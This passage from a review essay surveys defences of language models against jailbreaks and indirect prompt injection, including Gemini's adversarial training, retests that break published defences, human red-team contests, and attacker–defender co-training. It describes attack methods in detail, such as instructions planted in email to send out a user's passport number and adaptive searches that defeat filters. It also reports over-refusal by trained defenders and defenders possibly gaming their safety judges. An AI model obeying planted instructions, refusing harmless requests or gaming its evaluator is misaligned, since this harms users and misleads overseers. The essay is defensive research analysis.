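There is less evidence on models that write text, and it is less encouraging. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen models of three sizes and found that larger ones took more resources to attack but were not correspondingly better at resisting jailbreaks. *EvoDefense* (2026), which repeats a defence loop for chat models, found that most of the improvement came by the second round, with little consistent gain after two to five rounds. It treats this as a sign of efficiency. Given the Go experiment, a flat success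 rate could equally mean that the attacker has stopped finding new attacks.

### What language models can do that KataGo cannot

Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this hard in Go, it will probably be harder in open-ended applications. The argument is persuasive as applied to a model's weights, because an email from a stranger can vary in many more ways than a ring of stones on a Go board.

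But KataGo has to defend itself with its own moves, and a single bad one can lose the game, whereas a language model can have protection outside its weights. The nearest equivalent to such protection in Go was search, which worked much better against the atari and stall adversaries than against $a_9$.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) compares two such protections. A set of learned defences blocked 94% of injected instructions in a static test and 87% once attackers adapted to the defences. A separate, enforced limit on who can authorise an action held against all 12 adaptive attempts to get past it. Twelve is a small number, but the limit also held in an exhaustive check of the possible cases. It doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so a new kind of attack gives the attacker much less of an advantage.

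An attacker's access to the victim also matters. The Go adversaries could train against a frozen victim for as long as their budget allowed, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for repeated attempts and change the defence while they continue, as Anthropic does with its filters. Tseng and colleagues mention such defences as a possible way forward for Go.

Permissions can't help when the answer itself is harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon. The developer then has to rely on the model's training and on filters. Even a filter that blocks every known jailbreak needs testing against new attackers.

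## Google's Gemini and defences tested by attackers who adapt

Google DeepMind would have overestimated one of its own defences if it had tested it only against old attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore instructions planted in material such as emails and calendar invitations. The team first tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks it had developed against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time against the old model but only 18% of the time against the new one. The team then let its automated attackers work on Gemini 2.5 directly, and in one scenario the best attack succeeded in 94.6% of tests.

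### A simulated assistant and its attackers

The team built a simulated assistant that could use tools such as email and a calendar. Each test began with an invented conversation that included private information, such as the user's passport number. The user then asked for a summary of the latest email, which contained the attack. The attack succeeded only if Gemini called the sending tool with the attacker's address and the correct private information, so a program could judge the result.

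The attacker had to write the text in advance, without seeing the conversation or the secret. Let $u$ be the user's conversation and request, $d$ the private information and $x$ the planted text, and let $A = 1$ if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The attacker wants:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{(u,d)}\big[A(u, d, x)\big]$$

In Mądry and colleagues' objective, the attacker chooses a new change for every input. Here a single text has to work across many conversations, which can only be harder:

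$$\max_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{(u,d)}\big[A(u,d,x)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(u,d)}\Big[\max_{x} A(u,d,x)\Big]$$

Shi and colleagues chose the harder version because an attacker who finds such a text can easily send it to thousands of people. They developed each attack on one set of conversations and scored it on another.

The team used three main automated attackers. The first paired a model that proposed wording with another that criticised it, guided by the probability Gemini assigned to the forbidden tool call. The second added random fragments of text to a blunt request and kept those that raised this probability. The third was a version of TAP, the branching search in PyRIT, and used only Gemini's output. Knowing only whether an injection worked gives a search little information, so the team scored near misses by how much editing would turn Gemini's output into the desired tool call.

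In every scenario, at least one attacker found a text that worked in more than 70% of tests against Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defences. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to develop. These figures are for the model alone, without the further guardrails in the public product.

### Eight defences, with and without adaptation

Before retraining the model, the team tried eight defences that don't change its weights. The table gives the success rate of the best of the three attackers in one scenario, where the goal is to steal a passport number through the calendar. Without any defence, the best attack succeeded every time.

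| Defence added to Gemini 2.0 | Attacks developed without the defence | Attacks developed against it |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting (marks retrieved text as untrusted) | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning placed after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for improbable strings of text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
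| Gemini checks the exchange itself | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that reads the retrieved text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier that reads the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adaptation raised the attackers' best success rate against six of the eight defences. Individual attackers sometimes improved by much more than the best rate did. Against spotlighting, the success rate of the attacker with the critic rose from 18% to 82%.

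For the other two defences, the old attacks did better than the new ones. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give an attacker noisy feedback, which makes the search harder without making the system safe. Such a defence would look strong in an adaptive test unless testers also replayed attacks from elsewhere. Developers should therefore run both kinds of test and rely on the worse result. For the classifier that reads the retrieved text, the worse result is an attack success rate of 68.2%, compared with 14.8% in the other test.

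The most effective defence was a classifier that checks whether Gemini's response plausibly follows from the user's request. It isn't given the attacker's text, so an attacker can't influence it directly. But Shi and colleagues caution that the warning and the classifiers probably suit their simple scenarios, in which the attacker needs only one extra tool call, and may do worse against longer attacks. The warning also tells Gemini not to expose private information, so it could get in the way of a user who wants to send a passport number to somebody they trust.

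### Training Gemini on successful attacks

The team used its two best defences to produce training data for Gemini 2.5:

1. It generated varied conversations involving many tools and many kinds of private information.
2. The three attackers found texts that worked, and another program rewrote these into thousands of variants.
3. Gemini answered the attacked prompts again with the warning in place. The team kept the answers that did what the user had asked, using the classifier to remove any that still followed the attacker.

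Training on these answers taught Gemini to respond as if the warning were there. The team also used reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own responses instead of from prepared answers. The training data included the email tool, but the team left out the calendar tool to test whether the resistance would carry over to it.

It carried over only in part. The average success rate across the three attackers and both tools fell from about 89% on Gemini 2.0 to 42% on Gemini 2.5. Attacks made of random fragments almost stopped working, but TAP, which writes ordinary language, still succeeded 53.6% of the time with the email tool and 94.6% with the calendar. Shi and colleagues also used the same attack programs in training and testing, so even the better figures are weak evidence of how the model would hold up against a different kind of attacker.

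Adding the warning to the retrained model reduced TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario to 6.2%. Shi and colleagues present this as a case for layering defences, and the result supports that. But the warning, a sentence in the prompt, had already reduced the rate to 10.8% on the older model without retraining, so it helped far more than the retraining did in this scenario.

Their claim that the training did no noticeable harm to Gemini's other abilities is plausible but thinly supported. They cite a public leaderboard on which the model matched other top models. Comparing Gemini with the same model trained without the attacks would have been a better test.

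They had also run these attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and found that general improvements didn't bring similar gains in resistance. Models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better.

### What Google has reported since

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes something close to a full hardening loop for Gmail, Docs and Google's other Workspace products. In this loop, Google collects attacks from its own red team, automated attackers, paid outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce and catalogue each attack and assign it to somebody. A program then generates variants, which Google uses to retrain filters, rewrite instructions and train Gemini. Finally, Google runs simulated attacks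 with and without each new defence.

The cycle assigns responsibility for repairs more clearly than most official guidance does. Its weak point may be the test, because the generated variants that Google keeps out of training come from the same catalogued attacks as the training examples. Anthropic's tests on imitated jailbreaks have the same limitation. Google's automated red team does revise its attacks, so the company may well know how its defences perform against attackers who adapt, but Gavish gives no success rates that would let outsiders judge this.

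Google also published less about Gemini 3 than about Gemini 2.5. VentureBeat found that the launch materials described stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no figures. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concerns severe risks such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and prompt injection is not one of its risk areas. For the current generation, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists mitigations at several layers, including model training, safeguards while the model runs and monitoring after launch.

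In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, outside researchers (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replayed 2,679 successful attacks from a public contest. Of these, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain for the same reason as the drop from 92% to 18%. The collection included attacks written against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none written against Gemini 3 Pro.

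### Twelve published defences retested

Google's misleading first test was not unusual. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

For each defence, the team chose the type of attack they thought most likely to work. The automated attacks all repeatedly proposed texts, scored the results, kept the promising ones and revised them. Some followed gradients, some used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model, and some had a language model rewrite earlier attempts. The team set no tight limit on computing because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how much computing it took to break.

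Four of the defences had their own test settings. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a defensive prompt tuned against known jailbreaks. They succeeded in every case tested against Circuit Breakers (a training method against jailbreaks), StruQ (which trains a model to separate instructions from data) and Data Sentinel (a detector).

The team tested the other eight on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for agents. One was Meta SecAlign, the trained model that had done badly on the email contest's attacks. Its makers reported a 2% attack success rate with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search reached 96%. The table shows the remaining seven on two models. "Fixed" is the success rate of a standard template, and "adaptive" is the share of scenarios in which the search found a working attack within 800 tries.

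| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | Adaptive | Tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request after the retrieved text | 21% | 95% | 73% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
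| Model Armor (Google's commercial filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (runs the model twice) | 0% | 89% | 58% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns give the strongest evidence against static testing. The fixed template never worked on that model, even with no defence, so any product placed in front of it would have recorded zero successful attacks.

The results also suggest that "broken" is too strong a word for some of the defences. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard cut it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these rates, which is likely but untested. PIGuard also reduced the share of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

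Attacks on the MELON defence succeed more often when the attacker knows how it works. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the retrieved text must have prompted them. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a search for attacks designed without knowledge of this method succeeded 76% of the time. When the attacker knew the method, it wrote text that affected the two runs differently, and the success rate rose to 95%.

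These attackers had an easier job than the ones in the Gemini experiments. The search could tune its text to each scenario, which puts it on the right-hand side of the inequality above, and it received feedback, including the filters' confidence scores, that somebody emailing a stranger would not get. But it typically needed between 13 and 110 tries to succeed once, depending on the model and defence, and an attacker can practise against a downloaded copy of an open filter without anyone noticing.

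Nasr and colleagues did not repair any of the twelve defences and then attack the revised versions, so their results can't show whether those versions would have lasted longer. They advise against designing defences to stop their particular attacks, since such defences could fail against new ones.

### People as attackers

The same team ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text, but nobody told them which defences were in use.

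On 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the participants together succeeded in all 29 and the search in 69%. Much of that advantage came from the number of participants. Three people tried every scenario; the best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. The search had only one run at each scenario, while hundreds of people could start from different ideas. Restarting the search several times on each scenario might have made the comparison fairer.

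Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, regularly recruits human attackers through such contests. Dziemian and colleagues describe one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. A program checked the action, and in most scenarios a language model also judged the answer. The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

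Despite the low figure, participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. However, they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack.

Successful attacks also differed in how well they transferred to other models. Those that beat Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that beat Qwen3 VL, a weaker open model, worked on Opus. A blue team that wants a demanding held-out test should therefore collect attacks on the most resistant model it can find, even if there are only a few dozen. Skilled attackers are also scarce. One participant wrote an entire family of nearly identical texts that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

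Gray Swan gives each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on open models. The British and American government testers, AISI and CAISI, receive all the attacks. The stated purpose is robustness research, so labs can use the attacks to fix their models as well as test them. Gray Swan also published a testing kit and 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model, and it offers to run its full benchmark on request. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier contest, submissions also feed public benchmarks and leaderboards. Labs may train on these attacks, so held-out collections need constant replacement.

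The contests have become frequent. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched its platform for agents in October with its largest contest yet. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan released new scenarios every week until 2 November. It runs the agents in closed test environments, watches for escapes and bans participants who ignore a misbehaving agent.

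Finding enough people to attack these systems is getting harder. In 2024 the best attacker on the platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent, however, may involve setting up web pages or planting text in a forum. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. In response, the company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates. If the good attackers have stayed away, a contest with few successful attacks could be as misleading as the stalled Go adversaries were.

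### Limiting the damage by design

Some security specialists conclude that hardening can't end the problem and that developers should put more effort into preparing for its failure. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so an organisation should assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call.

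He advises constraining the system with safeguards that don't involve a language model, and logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model. Most people who discuss hardening assume the product will ship and don't mention this last option.

He points to work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this approach. Their design, CaMeL, treats the model as an untrusted component. Nasr and colleagues class it as "plan-then-execute", meaning the system plans its steps from the user's request before any outside text can influence them. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The plan is to fetch the email, summarise it and show the result. An instruction inside the email to forward the user's passport number cannot make the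 system send it, because the plan is already fixed and has no sending step.

This gives a kind of guarantee that training and filters can't, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. The enforced limit in *Composable Trust for Language Models* works the same way in this respect. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their retest because the attacks were certain to fail in most of their scenarios. Several of these researchers had also worked on CaMeL, so they are not neutral, but readers can check their argument because it follows from the design.

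Nasr and colleagues say that such designs fit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce the agent's usefulness. If a user says "do whatever my manager asks in this email", no one can plan the task without reading the email. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these designs on tasks of that kind, where the outside text has to influence the plan. That test would be more informative than the one they skipped, and much harder.

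### What a restricted design leaves to the model

Even with a fixed plan, the model has to make judgements about the text it reads. In one of the contest's scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. An attacker sends a marketing message with instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A fixed plan with no step for marking emails would prevent the first action but not the omission, because the model has to read the emails to decide which are urgent. The user could therefore miss the deadline even if the agent stayed within its permissions.

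For that kind of harm, the developer depends on the model's own resistance. Shi and colleagues therefore call adversarial training necessary but insufficient, and propose combining it with designs such as CaMeL. Dziemian and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the contest results, arguing that because attacks work across so many models, systems should restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from influencing which actions they take.

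Google already combines trained defences with fixed rules in Workspace. Gavish lists rules that require the user's confirmation, clean up web addresses and restrict which tools can follow one another. Staff can change these rules through a settings file much faster than they can retrain a model. The rules can therefore contain a new attack while a slower repair is under way, and they limit the damage if that repair works only on the attacks it was trained on.

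## Training attacker and defender models together

Google collected attacks first and trained Gemini 2.5 on them afterwards. Co-training is meant to remove the delay between finding an attack and training against it. An attacking model and a defending model learn in the same training run, so when the defender learns to resist a trick, the attacker stops earning rewards for it and has to look for another. Researchers call this self-play when both sides start from the same model.

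The idea builds on work by Perez and co-authors, who in 2022 trained one language model to attack another, and on MART, a 2023 method that alternated between automated attacks and retraining the defender.

A co-training run repeats the first four steps of the hardening loop hundreds of times without human help. The training also includes harmless requests, and the defender loses reward for refusing them, which covers part of the fifth step. People still decide when to stop and whether to release the result.

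### Why the two sides can go round in circles

Rock-paper-scissors shows how co-training can fail. Suppose the attacker starts with rock, and each side in turn picks the move that beats the other's latest one. The defender plays paper, the attacker switches to scissors, and the defender switches to rock. The attacker then plays paper, the defender plays scissors, and the attacker returns to rock. Each new move beats the opponent's current one, but neither side becomes harder to beat.

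In fictitious play, a procedure from game theory, each side chooses its best reply to the whole record of the other's past moves. If the attacker has played rock four times, paper three times and scissors three times, the defender's best reply is still paper, but it wins only four games in ten, draws three and loses three. As the record grows, such imbalances shrink, and each side's overall mixture approaches one third of each move. The individual moves keep changing, however, so a developer who releases only the latest version of a defender doesn't automatically get the benefit of the balanced mixture.

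When both players choose each move a third of the time, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. This is a Nash equilibrium. Let $u_A$ and $u_D$ be the average payoffs of the attacker and defender, and $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ their strategies. The pair $(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*)$ is an equilibrium if, for every alternative $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$:

$$u_A(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \ge u_A(\pi_A, \pi_D^*) \quad \text{and} \quad u_D(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \ge u_D(\pi_A^*, \pi_D)$$

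The game is zero-sum if one side's gain is always the other's loss, so that $u_A = -u_D$. Fictitious play converges in any two-player zero-sum game with a finite list of moves if each side can find its exact best reply. Training a language model can at most find a better reply than the current one, and changing the answer to one prompt also changes the answers to others. A judge also determines the payoffs, so if it misses some kind of harm, the two models could reach an exact equilibrium with that harm still present.

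### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe Self-RedTeam, in which a single model attacks itself:

1. The model receives a plain request, which may be harmful or harmless, and rewrites it. It disguises a harmful request and makes a harmless one look suspicious.
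2. The same model, now playing the defender, answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the reasoning behind it.
3. A separate model, WildGuard, judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.
4. Training updates the shared weights using the results from both roles.

The defender earns a reward for a harmless answer and another for refusing harmful prompts or answering harmless ones. The attacker's rewards are the opposite, so it can also win by tricking the defender into refusing a harmless prompt. Smaller rewards encourage both roles to use the right format and the attacker to keep the original request's intent, so the game is no longer strictly zero-sum.

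For the pure zero-sum game, Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium responds safely to every prompt. If a refusal always earns the defender zero, the defender must average at least zero at equilibrium, since it could refuse everything. No prompt can then lead to an average below zero, because the attacker would switch to it. This argument is valid if the attacker is free to choose any prompt, but it doesn't show that training will reach the equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues say that reaching it exactly is difficult in practice.

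They trained five models with between 3 and 14 billion weights, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and Meta's Llama 3.1. One test was WildJailbreak, which contains disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them. On the harmful requests, the attack success rate against the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, fell by about half, from 74.2% to 37.2%. For the models with ordinary safety training, the abstract's larger figure of "up to 95%" corresponds to undisguised requests in another benchmark, where Llama's failures fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

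Training the attacker as well seems to help. When the researchers trained only the defender, on fixed attacks, Qwen2.5-14B still failed on 50.5% of the WildJailbreak requests. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than this simpler training, which seems reasonable.

Self-play also reduced mode collapse, the tendency of a trained attacker to repeat a few successful tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, often a variation on a disinformation campaign. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

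Training on the game alone, though, made the model worse at ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model, Qwen2.5-14B's win rate fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues fixed this by also training the model on its original version's answers to ordinary requests. This raised the win rate to 38.1% but lost some of the safety gain, as WildJailbreak failures rose from 27.2% to the 37.2% reported above.

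### AdvGame: two models whose goals are not opposites

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object to using one model as both attacker and defender. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, first released in December 2025, uses two separate models and drops the zero-sum rule.

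Suppose a judge scores each answer to a harmful request out of 10 for compliance and for deflection, which means engaging with the user while steering towards safe information. Working instructions might score 10 for compliance and 0 for deflection, a good deflection 0 and 9, and gibberish 0 and 0. The defender's goal is deflection. A zero-sum game rewards the attacker only for a low deflection score, so gibberish earns it as much as working instructions. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for compliance with harmful requests and deflection of harmless ones, so gibberish earns it nothing.

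The rewards come from comparisons, because Paulus and colleagues consider language models more reliable at choosing between two answers than at scoring one. For each original request, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender answers each of them twice. The judge picks the better answer to each prompt, and training makes the defender more likely to give it. The judge then compares the two winning answers to decide which prompt served the attacker better. A prompt that changes the meaning of the original request automatically loses to one that keeps it. Both models update after every batch, and a running average of each model's recent weights generates the next batch, so training loosely resembles playing against past opponents.

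Paulus and colleagues show that their game has a unique equilibrium. A penalty for drifting from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the ideal defender this form:

$$\pi_D^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $R$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, set at 0.1. If a harmful answer's reward is one point below a safe answer's, its odds relative to the safe answer fall by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. They never reach zero, so even at this equilibrium the model could occasionally give a harmful answer.

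The proof assumes that the defender can adjust its answer to each prompt independently. It also assumes that the ideal defender knows which original request each prompt came from, while the real defender sees only the prompt. This second assumption causes a problem if harmful and harmless requests can lead to the same prompt, because the best answer then depends on how often the attacker uses that prompt for each purpose. The proof requires the defender's problem to be separable from the attacker's, and in this case it is not.

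In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, attack success fell from 69.6% to 8.5% on WildJailbreak and from 31.6% to 4.7% on HarmBench's ready-made jailbreaks. General knowledge was unchanged, and the score on ArenaHard, a test of answers to difficult user requests, rose from 55.5% to 61.3%.

The method had a serious side effect on Llama 3.1 8B, whose compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless requests fell from 98.8% before training to 69.9% afterwards. Paulus and colleagues think this happened because the Llama attacker generated too narrow a range of suspicious-looking harmless prompts for the defender to train on. This is plausible, since Self-RedTeam's Llama defender showed a similar drop in their tests. If they are right, a weak attacker can make a defender less useful as well as less safe.

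Paulus and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time on Qwen. With the full method, attack success was 8.5% on WildJailbreak and 4.7% on HarmBench. With an attacker that never learned to jailbreak, the rates were 16.6% and 5.1%. Judging answers one at a time raised them to 30.8% and 14.1%, and generating text with the newest weights instead of the running average raised them to 49.5% and 19.9%. AdvGame's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the judge and the averaging, and less from the attacker's learning.

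### MAGIC: an attacker trained before the game

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses separate models, but trains them in turns. The researchers come from several institutions, including the laboratory that produced RvB. They first train the attacker on examples of 20 ways to disguise a request, such as role-play or translation, with reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Then, starting with the defender, each model trains for 15 steps while the other stays frozen.

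The defender earns 1 point for a safe answer and loses 1 for a harmful one. It gains another half point for correctly refusing or answering, and loses half a point for the wrong choice. The attacker gets the negative of this total, plus or minus half a point for format. These numbers determine how cautious the defender should be. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, and assume that answering a harmful request produces a harmful answer. The expected rewards are:

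$$\text{refuse: } 1.5p + 0.5(1-p), \qquad \text{answer: } -1.5p + 1.5(1-p)$$

Refusing is better whenever $p$ exceeds 25%. A refusal counts as a safe answer, so even an unnecessary one scores half a point. A developer who wanted fewer refusals could change these weights, but the right threshold depends on the product, and co-training can't determine it.

MAGIC cut attack success against Qwen2.5-7B from 70.1% to 19.8% on WildJailbreak and from 36.3% to 5.5% on HarmBench's jailbreaks. The model still complied with 96.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, and its AlpacaEval win rate barely changed. The 14-billion-parameter version lost some helpfulness, as its win rate fell from 38.1% to 31.0%.

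In Wen and colleagues' experiments, continuing to train the attacker improved helpfulness more than safety. When they froze the attacker after its initial training, attack success on WildJailbreak was 12.7%, lower than with the full method, but the AlpacaEval win rate dropped from 33.2% to 23.5%. When they removed the attacker and trained the defender on plain requests, the defender had not been trained to distinguish a suspicious style from a harmful purpose, and it complied with only 49.6% of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

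Wen and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee than Self-RedTeam's. In their equilibrium, every answer the defender might give is safe, whereas the earlier theorem allows an occasional harmful answer if the average is acceptable. They get this by requiring the defender to give the best possible answer to every prompt, including prompts the attacker would never use. Since a safe refusal is always available, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The theorem doesn't address how to get a trained model close to this equilibrium, which is the hard part.

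### Taking turns and keeping the attacker learning

It is unclear whether the two models should update together or alternate, because none of the papers compares the two approaches with everything else held constant. Paulus and colleagues updated both models at once and found training unstable with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. MAGIC uses GRPO with alternating updates, as does AdvGRPO, which was developed at Microsoft and described in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Alternation may have helped, but both methods also train the attacker before the defender starts learning, and AdvGRPO rescales each kind of reward separately so that none dominates.

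There is a good reason to give the attacker a head start. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task and rewards each according to how far it beats the group's average:

$$\text{advantage of attempt } i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. MAGIC uses groups of four. In one test, its attacker succeeded against the final defender 9% of the time. At that rate, about 69% of groups would contain no successes if the attempts were independent. The attacker can therefore stop improving because the defender blocks too many attempts for it to get useful feedback, and on a training chart this would look much like an equilibrium.

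Even with a head start, AdvGRPO's attacks became less varied during training, and two recent techniques failed to prevent this. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that less variety may leave the defender weaker against unfamiliar attacks. The result also qualifies Self-RedTeam's finding on mode collapse, because training against an opponent that keeps learning isn't always enough to keep attacks varied.

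An experiment in *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the variety of attacks used in training matters. The researchers trained one Llama defender on attacks found by their own attacker and another, by the same procedure, on attacks from PAIR. The PAIR-trained defender's average harm score fell by about 80% against PAIR but very little against three of the four other types of attack. The defender trained on the researchers' own attacks improved less against PAIR but more overall. After two more rounds of alternating attack and defence, its average harm score had fallen from 0.479 to 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1.

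CHASE also shows why success rates need to be reported with a measure of severity. Over the three rounds, the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76%, but the answers it obtained became vaguer and less convincing, and their average harm score fell by more than half.

Training made the defender much less helpful. The first-round defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, which the abstract reports as "0% false-refusal", but it complied with only 44.4% of the safe requests in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a Linux computer. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that the refusals are understandable because they cluster around fiction and role-play, which jailbreaks often use, but such refusals would still hinder people writing fiction. They report no such figures for the later rounds, where the defender was safer and may have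 refused even more.

### How robust are the final defenders?

All the defenders discussed here are small open models with at most 14 billion parameters, although OpenAI has applied self-play on a much larger scale with GPT-Red. The tests cover only jailbreaks, so they provide no direct evidence on prompt injection.

The three main papers also ran adaptive attacks. The table gives attack success rates against Qwen2.5-7B and versions of it trained with each method. X-Teaming is an attack carried out over several turns of conversation. A dash marks a combination the paper did not test.

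| Attack | Tested by | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Liu and colleagues | 30.5% | 18.5% | – | – |
| PAIR | Paulus and colleagues | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | – |
| PAIR | Wen and colleagues | 44.4% | 31.9% | – | 25.3% |
| TAP | Paulus and colleagues | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% | – |
| TAP | Wen and colleagues | 63.8% | 40.0% | – | 35.6% |
| GCG | Paulus and colleagues | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | – |
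| GCG | Wen and colleagues | 43.9% | 22.5% | – | 11.3% |
| X-Teaming | Liu and colleagues | 88.0% | 80.0% | – | – |
| X-Teaming | Wen and colleagues | 94.9% | 89.9% | – | 85.4% |

Co-training helped in every row of the table. But Self-RedTeam's failure rate against PAIR ranges from 18.5% to 37.2% depending on who ran the test, so the table can't show whether AdvGame is better than MAGIC. The X-Teaming results are the most worrying, because attackers that could hold a conversation still succeeded on at least 80% of the harmful requests. AdvGame's weakest result is against GCG's unreadable text, and Paulus and colleagues deliberately trained it only against readable attacks.

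The choice of judge may matter even more. In MAGIC's main results, a model called Qwen3Guard judged the answers both during training and in the final test. By that measure, MAGIC reduced failures on 320 undisguised HarmBench requests from 25.0% to 1.9%. With GPT-4o as judge, failures fell from 25.6% to 13.4%, so the trained model's failure rate was about seven times as high as under Qwen3Guard. Wen and colleagues attribute this gap to GPT-4o's finer and stricter grading, and differences between the two test set-ups may also have contributed. The defender may also have learned to produce answers that Qwen3Guard in particular rates as safe.

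Self-RedTeam's defender, which trained with WildGuard, shows a similar gap: 4.7% under Qwen3Guard and 19.4% under GPT-4o. So if the defenders are exploiting their judges, several safety classifiers may share the weakness. Liu and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They found gains with judges not used in training, and when they trained with Qwen3Guard and tested with WildGuard, the results were slightly better than before.

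The attackers may share the defender's blind spots too. In the Qwen experiments with AdvGame and MAGIC, the attacker and defender both started from Qwen2.5-7B. MAGIC's tests with PAIR and TAP also used Qwen2.5-7B to write the attacks, with at most three rounds to refine them. Tseng and colleagues suspected that shared blind spots explained KataGo's weakness.

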